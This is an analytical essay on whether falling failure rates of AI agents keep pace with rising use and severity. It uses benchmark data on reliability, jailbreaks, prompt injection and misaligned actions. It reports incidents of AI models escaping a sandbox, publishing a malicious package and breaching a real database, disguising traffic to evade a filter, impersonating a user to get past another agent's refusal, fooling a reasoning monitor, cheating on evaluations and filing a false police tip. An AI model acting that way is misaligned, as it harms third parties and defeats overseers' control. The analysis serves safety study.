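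Under such a scheme, rising capability tightens the requirement in jumps. Suppose an agent sometimes runs a command that wipes the wrong database. While the agent can reach only a test copy, the failure is minor. Once it can reach a company's live records, the same command may be a major failure, and the allowed probability falls by a factor of 100 even though the agent's error rate has not changed.

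AI developers already sort capabilities into classes. OpenAI considers a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. But the definition sets no allowed probability of failure, so a developer that wanted to set a maximum failure rate would still have to choose one for each class.

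### Should large accidents count for more than their size?

With a fixed budget, a tenfold rise in severity calls for a tenfold cut in the failure rate. A regulator that especially wants to avoid large accidents can raise severity to a power a, greater than one:

required failure rate = B / (N × s^a).

With a = 2, a failure that does ten times the harm must be a hundred times rarer. (B then limits the total of the penalised harms, so its units change.) The Netherlands has a guideline of this form for hazardous industrial sites. The yearly probability of an accident that kills ten or more people should be at most 1 in 100,000. The limit is 1 in 10 million for a hundred or more deaths and 1 in a billion for a thousand or more.

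The FAA's limits fall a hundredfold from each class to the next, which implies that a is 2 if harm rises tenfold per class and 1 if it rises a hundredfold.

One reason for an exponent above one is that large accidents overwhelm the people who deal with them. A region with 50 intensive-care beds can treat 200 patients over a year but not 200 on the same night. A security firm that can help one hacked hospital a week can't help thirty at once, and a model that runs an attack for $50 makes thirty simultaneous attacks affordable. Very large accidents may also destroy things that nobody can replace.

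There is also a good argument against an exponent above one. With a = 2, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 10,000 accidents that kill one person each, so a regulator would accept thousands more deaths in small accidents to prevent the large one. If the analyst has already included overwhelmed hospitals and lasting economic damage in s, the exponent counts them twice. An exponent above one is therefore easiest to justify when s covers only the direct harm and the indirect harm grows faster than the direct harm. For ordinary business losses, a = 1 is probably enough.

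When a > 1, average severity no longer determines the required failure rate. Suppose every failure of one agent costs $1,000. Another agent's failures usually cost nothing, but one in a thousand costs $1 million. Both average $1,000 per failure, so they have the same required rate when a = 1. With a = 2, the second agent must fail 1,000 times less often than the first.

The required rate falls at the growth rate of N plus the exponent a times the growth rate of s. The table assumes that the budget is constant and that use doubles every 20 months, the rate at which OpenAI's user count grew over the year to September 2026. It also assumes that task length doubles every 4.7 months, as it does for cyber tasks.

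| How severity grows | Required rate halves every (a = 1) | Required rate halves every (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 months | 20 months |
| With the square root of task length | 6.4 months | 3.8 months |
| In proportion to task length | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |

Over a year, the required failure rate becomes 1.5 times stricter in the first row and 52 times stricter in the bottom right corner. The available data on harm are not enough to determine which row is closest to the truth, so uncertainty about severity matters far more here than uncertainty about the number of users.

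### Repairs, defenders and permissions

Severity may rise more slowly than capability, or even fall, because a capable agent may repair its own failures. For example, it may notice that it has deleted the wrong file and restore it before anyone needs it. If an agent repairs half of its failures and its successor does three times as much damage per unrepaired failure, the successor has to repair five in six to keep average severity constant. That may be achievable for coding mistakes when there is a backup, but it is impossible for emails that have already reached customers.

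Models' ability to correct their own errors also does little about misuse, because a jailbroken model that completes an attack has made no mistake that it would correct. The persistence that helps a model recover from errors can also cause other failures. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to a task. On the other hand, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task, which gives users a better chance of catching mistakes early.

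Defenders gain from the same abilities. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. Each repair reduces what a jailbroken model can do. But the flaws still have to be repaired after they are found, and an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw.

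Suppose a network has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each. The attacker has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If defenders remove 90 of the flaws, that chance falls to 40%, but if the attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw then rises to 20%, it climbs to 89%. Defenders therefore benefit most if they get new models first and act quickly. In mid-2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, matched the cyber skills of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

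Permissions offer the most direct control, because an agent that can spend at most $1,000 can't lose $10 million, however capable it is, as long as it stays within its limits. Suppose a failure does $1,000 of harm within the limits and $10 million outside them. If the agent gets outside in one failure out of 10,000, the average harm per failure is about $2,000. If a more capable agent with the same permissions gets outside in one failure out of 100, the average is about $101,000. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a vulnerability in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files beyond it. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity. In the July incidents, a misconfiguration had left internet access open, so the chance of escape depends on the people who set the limits as well as on the model.

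## Are AI agents becoming more reliable as fast as they become more capable?

An agent can fail at an ordinary task even when no one attacks it. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues list it among several agents that looked capable in internal tests but failed in use. Such tests usually measure average accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes, but two agents with the same average can be very different to work with.

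### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of their runs over a set of 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of solving each task on each run. If both attempt every task five times, the first solves 80 tasks on all five runs. The second solves only about 33 on all five (100 × 0.8^5), though it solves almost all 100 at least once.

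The two agents have equal failure rates, so at the same exposure and severity they use up the same amount of the harm budget. But people can learn which 20 tasks the first agent can't do and stop assigning them to it, which is why Rabanser and colleagues consider it safer to deploy. The second agent has an advantage when wrong answers are easy to detect, because a second attempt fixes 80% of its failures. Retrying doesn't help if the agent has already paid a refund to the wrong customer.

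### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, a test of general assistants whose 165 validation tasks involve browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The second was τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service and lets the agent change bookings and pay refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

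The team ran each agent on every task five times, turning off the randomness in the model's choice of words where the developer allowed it. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their finished work. They scored each of four dimensions from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the score measures | Newer models compared with older ones |
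|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, take similar actions and use similar resources | Little improvement; smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | Accuracy with faults, new data formats or reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy | Modest gains with reworded instructions; most models already coped well with the rest |
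| Predictability | How closely the agent's stated confidence matches the outcomes | Better calibration; mixed results at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | One minus the probability of breaking a rule times the average severity of a violation | Far fewer violations |

Overall reliability, the average of the first three scores, rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and tiny on GAIA, possibly because GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways.

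Agents' calibration clearly improved. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on, for example, 70% of the tasks for which it states 70% confidence. But an agent that states 70% confidence for every task and succeeds on 70% of them is also perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which results to check. For that, the agent must state higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Agents generally got better at this on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. If 100 of 1,000 results are wrong and a reviewer has time to check 200, checking at random will find about 20 of the errors. If the agent were less confident in every wrong result than in any correct one, checking the 200 least confident results would find all 100.

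An agent's failure rate can fall while its reliability score stays flat, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their scores to be independent of accuracy. Their formula for the consistency of outcomes gives each task a score of (2q − 1)^2, where q is the share of runs on which the agent succeeds. An agent that fails five runs out of five is perfectly consistent and scores 1. If a later model succeeds on four of the five, the score drops to 0.36, although the failure rate has fallen from 100% to 20%. Judged against a harm budget, the later model is clearly better. Low consistency therefore means that failures are hard to predict, but it is a poor guide to how many there are.

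The safety score is closer to the measure a harm budget requires. On τ-bench, a language model checked the full record of each conversation for unauthorised changes, wrong payments, missing identity checks and customers persuading the agent to break the airline's policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. However, the score counts a high-severity violation only four times as much as a low-severity one, while the FAA requires each class of failure to be at least a hundred times rarer than the next less severe class.

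Each model also had only 130 runs, five on each of 26 tasks. By the 3/n rule, even 130 runs without a violation would only show that the violation rate was below about 2.3%, and only if the runs were independent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work agents do, that the language model used as a judge may be unreliable, and that other researchers could reasonably choose different scores. They also ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy.

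Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement even as agents become more capable. They accept that an agent that is always right is also always consistent, but current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Large-scale use strengthens their argument. An agent with 99.9% accuracy would look almost perfect on a benchmark, but it would fail a million times in a billion tasks, and being able to predict those failures would matter a great deal.

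### How long a task can an agent complete?

The evaluation organisation METR measures capability by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined an agent's *50% time horizon* as the time humans typically take for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method:

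1. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed.
2. Run the agent six times on each task.
3. Fit a curve that gives the agent's probability of success for each length of task.
4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for the 80% horizon.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

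GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. By early 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite contained few tasks that long, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

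METR finds very similar trends in time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, so the 50% horizon has stayed a roughly constant multiple of the 80% horizon. If GPT-5's multiple of 5.5 also holds for Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon is a little over two hours.

Agents that cheat complicate the measurements further. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such runs. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes. Excluding rejected runs at that rate would lower a measured success rate of 50% to 42% or less.

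*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Agents did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. For example, METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

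### From a 50% horizon to 99.9%

An agent that succeeds half the time is far from meeting the failure rates that a harm budget may require. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. His *constant-hazard model* assumes that an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. If that chance is h per minute, the probability of completing a task of t minutes is e^(−ht). At the 50% horizon T this probability is one half, so h = ln 2 / T, and

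probability of success = 2^(−t/T).

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate q:

t = T × ln(1/q) / ln 2.

If an agent's 50% horizon is 16 hours, or 960 minutes, its 99% horizon is 960 × 0.01005 / 0.693, which is about 14 minutes. Its 99.9% horizon is about 83 seconds. So an agent that completes half of the jobs that take a person two working days would meet a limit of one failure per thousand tasks only on jobs that a person can finish in 83 seconds or less.

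The model's mechanism is plausible, since a longer task offers more chances to make a mistake, and the model needs only one number per agent. It also implies that the 50% and 80% horizons should grow in parallel, as METR finds, but so does any curve that keeps its shape.

But the constant-hazard model puts GPT-5's 80% horizon at 44 minutes, and METR's figure is 25. GPT-5 therefore failed more often on short tasks than a constant hazard would predict from its 50% horizon. (This is a comparison with METR's fitted curve, not with the raw results.)

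The pattern of failures also doesn't fit a constant hazard. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If every run on tasks near its horizon had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of these tasks. GPT-5's success therefore depended mostly on which task it was given, rather than on chance errors during a run. When tasks are mixed like this, the ones an agent can't do cause many failures even at short lengths, which may explain why its 80% horizon is shorter than the constant-hazard model predicts.

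Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a further problem using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Without the assumption that difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. The estimate of 14 minutes at 99% falls in this range. Under a constant hazard, an agent should fail about ten times as often on a 30-minute task as on a 3-minute one, if both failure rates are low.

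Other curves can match GPT-5's results at both 50% and 80%, including the logistic curve that METR uses and a Weibull curve, in which the chance of a fatal mistake falls as the task goes on. The table applies all three curves to an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50%, assuming for the last two columns that the 80% horizon is 5.5 times shorter.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve | Falling hazard |
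|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.9 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 12 seconds | 3 seconds |

The constant-hazard figures are probably too optimistic, but nobody has the data to say by how much. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in 100 has a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

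### Lower failure rates or harder tasks?

On a fixed set of tasks, the horizon can rise only if agents complete more of those tasks, so longer horizons do mean a lower failure rate on a given task. Under a constant hazard, GPT-5 would fail on 7.3% of 15-minute tasks and Opus 4.6 on 1.4%.

For short tasks, the constant-hazard model makes the failure rate roughly proportional to t/T, so it halves whenever the horizon doubles. Metavert puts METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, or 4.2 months. The failure rate on a fixed short task would instead halve every 5.2 months with the logistic curve and every 6.4 months with the Weibull curve. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%,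 while a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

By all three estimates, reliability is improving much faster than OpenAI's user count is growing, which took about 20 months to double at its latest pace. If the severity of failures grows with the square root of task length, the required failure rate halves every 6.4 months, and all three estimated rates of improvement are fast enough or nearly so. If severity grows in proportion to task length, the required rate halves every 3.8 months, and none of the three keeps up. They also could not offset a doubling of users every six weeks, as OpenAI's agents had in the summer of 2026.

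These estimates come from self-contained tasks that a computer can check, and agents do worse on messier work. In November 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the research tasks that staff delegated to them and that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Months earlier, METR had measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for an older model. Success also varied with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

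*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with extrapolations of METR's trend. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The comparison is rough because Naam's METR figures are estimates derived from another capability index. But METR gives reasons to expect a gap. Its tasks need little background knowledge, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found something similar when it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

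People also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a shift from short exchanges with a chatbot to long tasks that agents carry out over minutes or hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September, agents at the company were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If so, the tasks its researchers assign have become harder more slowly than the agents have improved.

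However, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate overstates how well the agent would do alone. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants could spread despite their imperfect reliability because people review their work. In their example, an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if nobody checks its work.

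If users lengthen their tasks as fast as horizons grow, the ratio of task length to horizon (t/T) stays constant, and so does the failure rate per task. Under a constant hazard, someone who moves from 15-minute tasks with GPT-5 to 79-minute tasks with Opus 4.6 will see 7.3% of tasks fail with either model. If they delegate the same total amount of work, they will have about a fifth as many failures, each wasting about five times as much work. If they delegate the same number of tasks, they will have just as many failures, and the wasted work will grow fivefold.

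## Have safety failures fallen as fast as use and severity have risen?

An agent that fails at an ordinary task usually wastes somebody's time, but jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent reads) and misaligned actions can do much more harm. Anthropic tests for all three before each major release and reruns some older models on the same tests, so readers of its system cards can compare model generations.

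### The break-even test

Suppose a new model lowers the failure rate from p0 to p1 while use grows by a factor G and severity by a factor S. Expected harm goes from N × p0 × s to (G × N) × p1 × (S × s), so it rises if

S > p0 / (p1 × G).

If the failure rate halves and use grows 1.5 times, severity can grow to 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 times its earlier level before total harm rises. If this ratio is below 1, total harm rises even if severity stays the same.

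The formula uses only the ratio of the two models' failure rates, so a test that overstates both real-world rates by the same factor, even tenfold, still gives the right answer. But both rates have to come from the same version of the same test.

### Harmful requests and jailbreaks

Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its most capable model in two forms. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards, for vetted organisations. Anthropic released their predecessor, Mythos Preview, only to a small group in April.

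In one test, Anthropic gives a coding agent 61 malicious requests, such as requests to write malware, ten times each and without external safeguards. Its June system card reports that Mythos Preview complied in 4.6% of runs, equivalent to about 3 of the 61 requests, and Mythos 5 in 9.8%, equivalent to about 6. A second test has 112 harmful computer-use tasks, such as collecting personal data without permission. Mythos Preview carried out the equivalent of 7 of them and Mythos 5 carried out 16.

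By September the rates had barely changed. On a slightly updated version of the coding test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 complied in 9.3% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 9.7%. The two models scored the same on the computer tasks. Claude Opus 5, released between them, did much better than both on the computer tasks (7 of 112) but much worse on the coding test (16.4%).

Part of the rise after Mythos Preview seems to be a side effect of making the model more helpful. The coding test also includes 61 legitimate requests that sound suspicious, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview helped with 91% of these and Mythos 5 with 99.6%. A harm budget counts the extra malware but not the extra legitimate work, so a developer could meet it by making a model refuse more requests of both kinds.

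These tests measure how willing a model is to give help that it should refuse. A jailbreak tries to make the model more willing, and in the public version it must also get past external safeguards. The break-even test needs failure rates, but Anthropic's summaries describe resistance to jailbreaks only in qualitative terms. In June the company judged that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but possible, and as of September it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1.

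Mythos 5 was somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to *prefill attacks*, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. It was also more likely to continue misbehaving when the prewritten text showed it already doing so. AISI saw this second weakness in its own tests. Anthropic considered it neither entirely new nor actively dangerous.

A product can improve even when its underlying model gets worse. In simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos Preview responded appropriately 70% of the time and Mythos 5 only 54%, though the margins of error (13 and 14 percentage points) overlap. In Anthropic's app, which adds standing instructions to every conversation, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96% of the time. Other companies' software that uses the model may not include those instructions.

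### Prompt injection

An attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises one of those inboxes. To test for this, the security company Gray Swan uses an automated attacker that has practised on earlier Claude models. The automated attacker makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the agent operates a computer. Anthropic's own browsing test made ten attempts in each of 129 settings in June and 110 settings in September.

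The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, without safeguards specific to prompt injection. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model.

| Setting | Mythos Preview (June) | Opus 4.8 (June) | Mythos 5 (June) | Fable 5 (Sept) | Opus 5 (Sept) | Fable 5.1 (Sept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.0% | 7.0% | 0.45% | 9.7% | 2.7% | 9.3% |
| Operating a computer | 0.43% | 7.1% | 0.82% | 2.5% | 0.18% | 0.07% |
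| Browsing | 5.9% | 31.5% | 29.7% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview in all three settings but better than Opus 4.8, the most capable model that the public could use until June. The new generation was therefore safer for most customers, though slightly more vulnerable for the few organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Against an older set of attacks, Mythos 5 was the best of the three. A hundred attempts broke it 4.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for Mythos Preview and 9.6% for Opus 4.8.

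Comparing hijacking rates across the two cards is misleading. In coding, the rate for the same underlying model rose from 0.45% in June to 9.7% in September. Anthropic tested the model alone in June but tested the public product in September. In that product, a classifier flags requests that may contain dangerous cyber content and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests to Fable 5 in this test, so a safeguard against misuse had made the product easier to hijack.

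In browsing, the rate for the same model fell from 29.7% to 6.0% because Anthropic had changed the settings, the attacks and the surrounding software. Comparing Mythos 5 in June with Fable 5.1 in September would suggest that browsing had become 11 times safer, but within the September test, Fable 5.1 was 2.3 times safer than Fable 5.

Even within one card, the ranking depends on the attacker. Gray Swan has built a stronger attacker for coding, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 87% of attempts against Fable 5, 91% against Opus 5 and 57% against Fable 5.1. Opus 5 had looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5 against the weaker attacker, but looked slightly less robust against the stronger one. Anthropic describes both attackers as unrealistically powerful, because real attackers don't know the exact target and risk being detected with every attempt.

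The clearest progress is on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with AISI, its American counterpart and several developers. Its 1,804 attacks came from public competitions, and each had worked against several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.6% of the time against Fable 5 and 0.1% against Fable 5.1. After 15 attempts, the success rates were 6.5% and 1.0%.

But these rates are so close to zero that they are hard to compare. Only five attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in more than 7,000 runs, and the same true rate could easily have produced two or ten by chance. Because of rounding, a fall from 0.6% to 0.1% could mean anything from a fourfold to a thirteenfold improvement. Anthropic also gives success rates by which model answered. Averaging those yields about 1.25% for Fable 5 and 0.07% for Fable 5.1, an eighteenfold improvement.

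### Misaligned actions

Anthropic's broadest test of alignment is an automated audit. For Mythos 5, one model ran about 2,900 sessions meant to draw out bad behaviour, and another model scored the results on several dozen measures. The scores are useful only for ranking models, because they depend on which scenarios Anthropic includes. Overall, Mythos 5 scored slightly worse than Mythos Preview and about the same as Opus 4.8. Opus 5 later scored better than Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 scored between the two.

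Mythos 5.1 also had mixed results. It ignored explicit restrictions less often than earlier models, and it tried to reach resources outside its sandbox much less often than Mythos 5. But it was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check. It was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to say something it knew was false when it judged the lie fairly harmless. Some of its training exercises had accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords, and the habit spread to other exercises before Anthropic removed the faulty ones from future training.

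*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports how often Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview took destructive actions in coding tests. When testers supplied the beginning of the model's work, Opus 4.6 went on to act destructively in 40–48% of cases and Mythos Preview in 18–25%, so the rate fell by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.7. If use stayed constant, total harm would still rise if severity grew by more than that factor. This is consistent with Anthropic's judgement that its best-aligned model carried the most risk.

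### What "fewer than 0.01%" means

The audit uses invented scenarios, but Anthropic also monitors most of what its models do inside the company. It reported that Mythos 5 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored *completions* (single pieces of output, such as a reply or one step of an agent's work). In one case, the model disguised its web traffic to get past a network filter, after noting in its reasoning that this could count as evading security controls. In another instance, a second agent refused to post a code review without the user's consent, so Fable 5.1 started another agent and introduced itself as the user.

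A rate below 0.01% means fewer than 100 such completions in a million, or fewer than 100,000 in a billion. If an agent needs 200 completions to finish a task, a rate just under the limit could affect almost one task in 50. Anthropic gives the same limit for each of two other Mythos 5 behaviours, reading more permission into instructions than they contained and fabricating security-relevant information, so the three rates could add up to almost 0.03%. It found scripts that carried out a workaround and then deleted themselves in fewer than 0.001% of completions, which could still mean almost 10,000 in a billion.

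Anthropic used the same upper limit, 0.01%, for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1. The true rate could have fallen 90-fold from one model to the next, from 0.009% to 0.0001%, or risen by the same factor. A break-even test needs the actual rates, or at least the numbers of detected cases and completions. Anthropic's one direct comparison is that Mythos 5 circumvented restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview did. If so, p0/p1 is about 1, and any growth in use or severity between the two models increased the expected harm.

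### Applying the test

Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks later. The table below uses two growth rates from OpenAI as stand-ins for growth in use over those weeks. Use would grow by about 10% in 12 weeks if it matched the latest growth in OpenAI's overall user count, or fourfold if it matched the growth of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026.

The last two columns show the factor by which severity could grow before total harm rose. The fourth row comes from an exercise described in the next section, in which a model can succeed only by attacking a system without permission.

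| Failure | Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 | Limit if use grows 10% | Limit if use grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, public benchmark, one attempt | 0.6% | 0.1% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Prompt injection while browsing | 6.0% | 2.6% | 2.1 | 0.57 |
| Prompt injection while coding, stronger attacker | 87% | 57% | 1.4 | 0.38 |
| Attack on an out-of-scope system | about 80% | about 30% | 2.4 | 0.67 |
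| Complying with malicious coding requests | 9.3% | 9.7% | 0.87 | 0.24 |

Nobody has measured how much severity grew over the summer. If it grew in proportion to the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, which doubles every 4.7 months, severity rose by about 50% in 12 weeks. If it grew with the square root of task length, it rose by 23%.

If use grew slowly, failure rates on the public benchmark, the browsing test and the out-of-scope attacks fell enough to offset a 50% rise in severity as well. The failure rate on the coding test with the stronger attacker fell enough to offset a 23% rise in severity, but not quite enough for 50%. The failure rate on malicious coding requests did not fall enough to offset even the growth in use alone.

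If use grew fast, only the public benchmark leaves any room for severity to rise, and it only just breaks even if severity rose by 50%. Its limit could be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.5 because its two rates are uncertain. The fast column matters most for prompt injection and misaligned actions, because those are mainly failures of agents, the products whose use has grown fastest.

All of these limits are too generous in one respect, because they assume that everyone switches to the new model the day it comes out. If a new model fails a sixth as often as its predecessor but handles only 60% of the traffic, the average failure rate falls by half instead of by five-sixths. Safeguards that hand requests to an older model have the same effect. In the stronger coding test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests that users would have thought they were sending to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack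 was on one of those requests, and none succeeded on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Developers also encourage more use with each release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a lower price and up to 30% faster output than the previous versions.

OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in the rate of unsatisfactory replies to mental health emergencies, which is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement on ordinary traffic. If that lower rate had lasted for the following year and messages had grown only as fast as the user count, total harm would have risen only if the average bad reply became more than 1.9 times as harmful. If messages had instead kept doubling every six months, total harm would have risen unless the average bad reply became at least 30% less harmful.

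### Failures on real systems

Anthropic's July disclosure of three break-ins during cybersecurity tests resembled one that OpenAI had made about its own models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis that added a fourth incident. In all four, a model had to retrieve hidden text from a fictional company's computer. The model's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access.

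In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the site from which most Python programmers install their software. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model then used to enter a real security company's database.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, each time with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote more often that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An analyst sorting failures by cause would therefore have classed the same event as a configuration error in July and as a misaligned action in September.

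Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The lower rate looks like progress, but Anthropic is cautious about it. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

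Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or one run in 23,500. It later widened the search to about 481 million records of many kinds and found seven runs in all, or one in 69 million. The second rate is about 2,900 times lower, even though it includes one more incident. Neither rate is based on the number of real opportunities for an incident, which were the runs in which a model was told to attack something and could reach the internet by accident.

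One in 23,500 is about 0.004%, so a developer could have incidents as serious as these and still truthfully report that they occurred in fewer than 0.01% of runs.

Monitors may miss the worst cases. Anthropic tested whether its new after-the-fact monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have caught the first three incidents. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor, too, that the environment was simulated. If models become more persuasive, the recorded failure rate can fall while the true rate stays the same. However, Anthropic's new system for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours.

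### A false tip to the police

Anthropic disclosed a different set of unintended actions on 9 October. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and less capable model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

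The instructions had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip therefore broke a stated requirement only if a false witness statement counts as destructive, and most people would probably say it does. Other models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to get data that its owners offered only for a fee.

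The tip did little damage because a spam filter caught it and no detective followed it up, but it still counts as a failure. If one such tip in ten reached an investigator and wasted a week of work, the average harm would be half a working day per tip.

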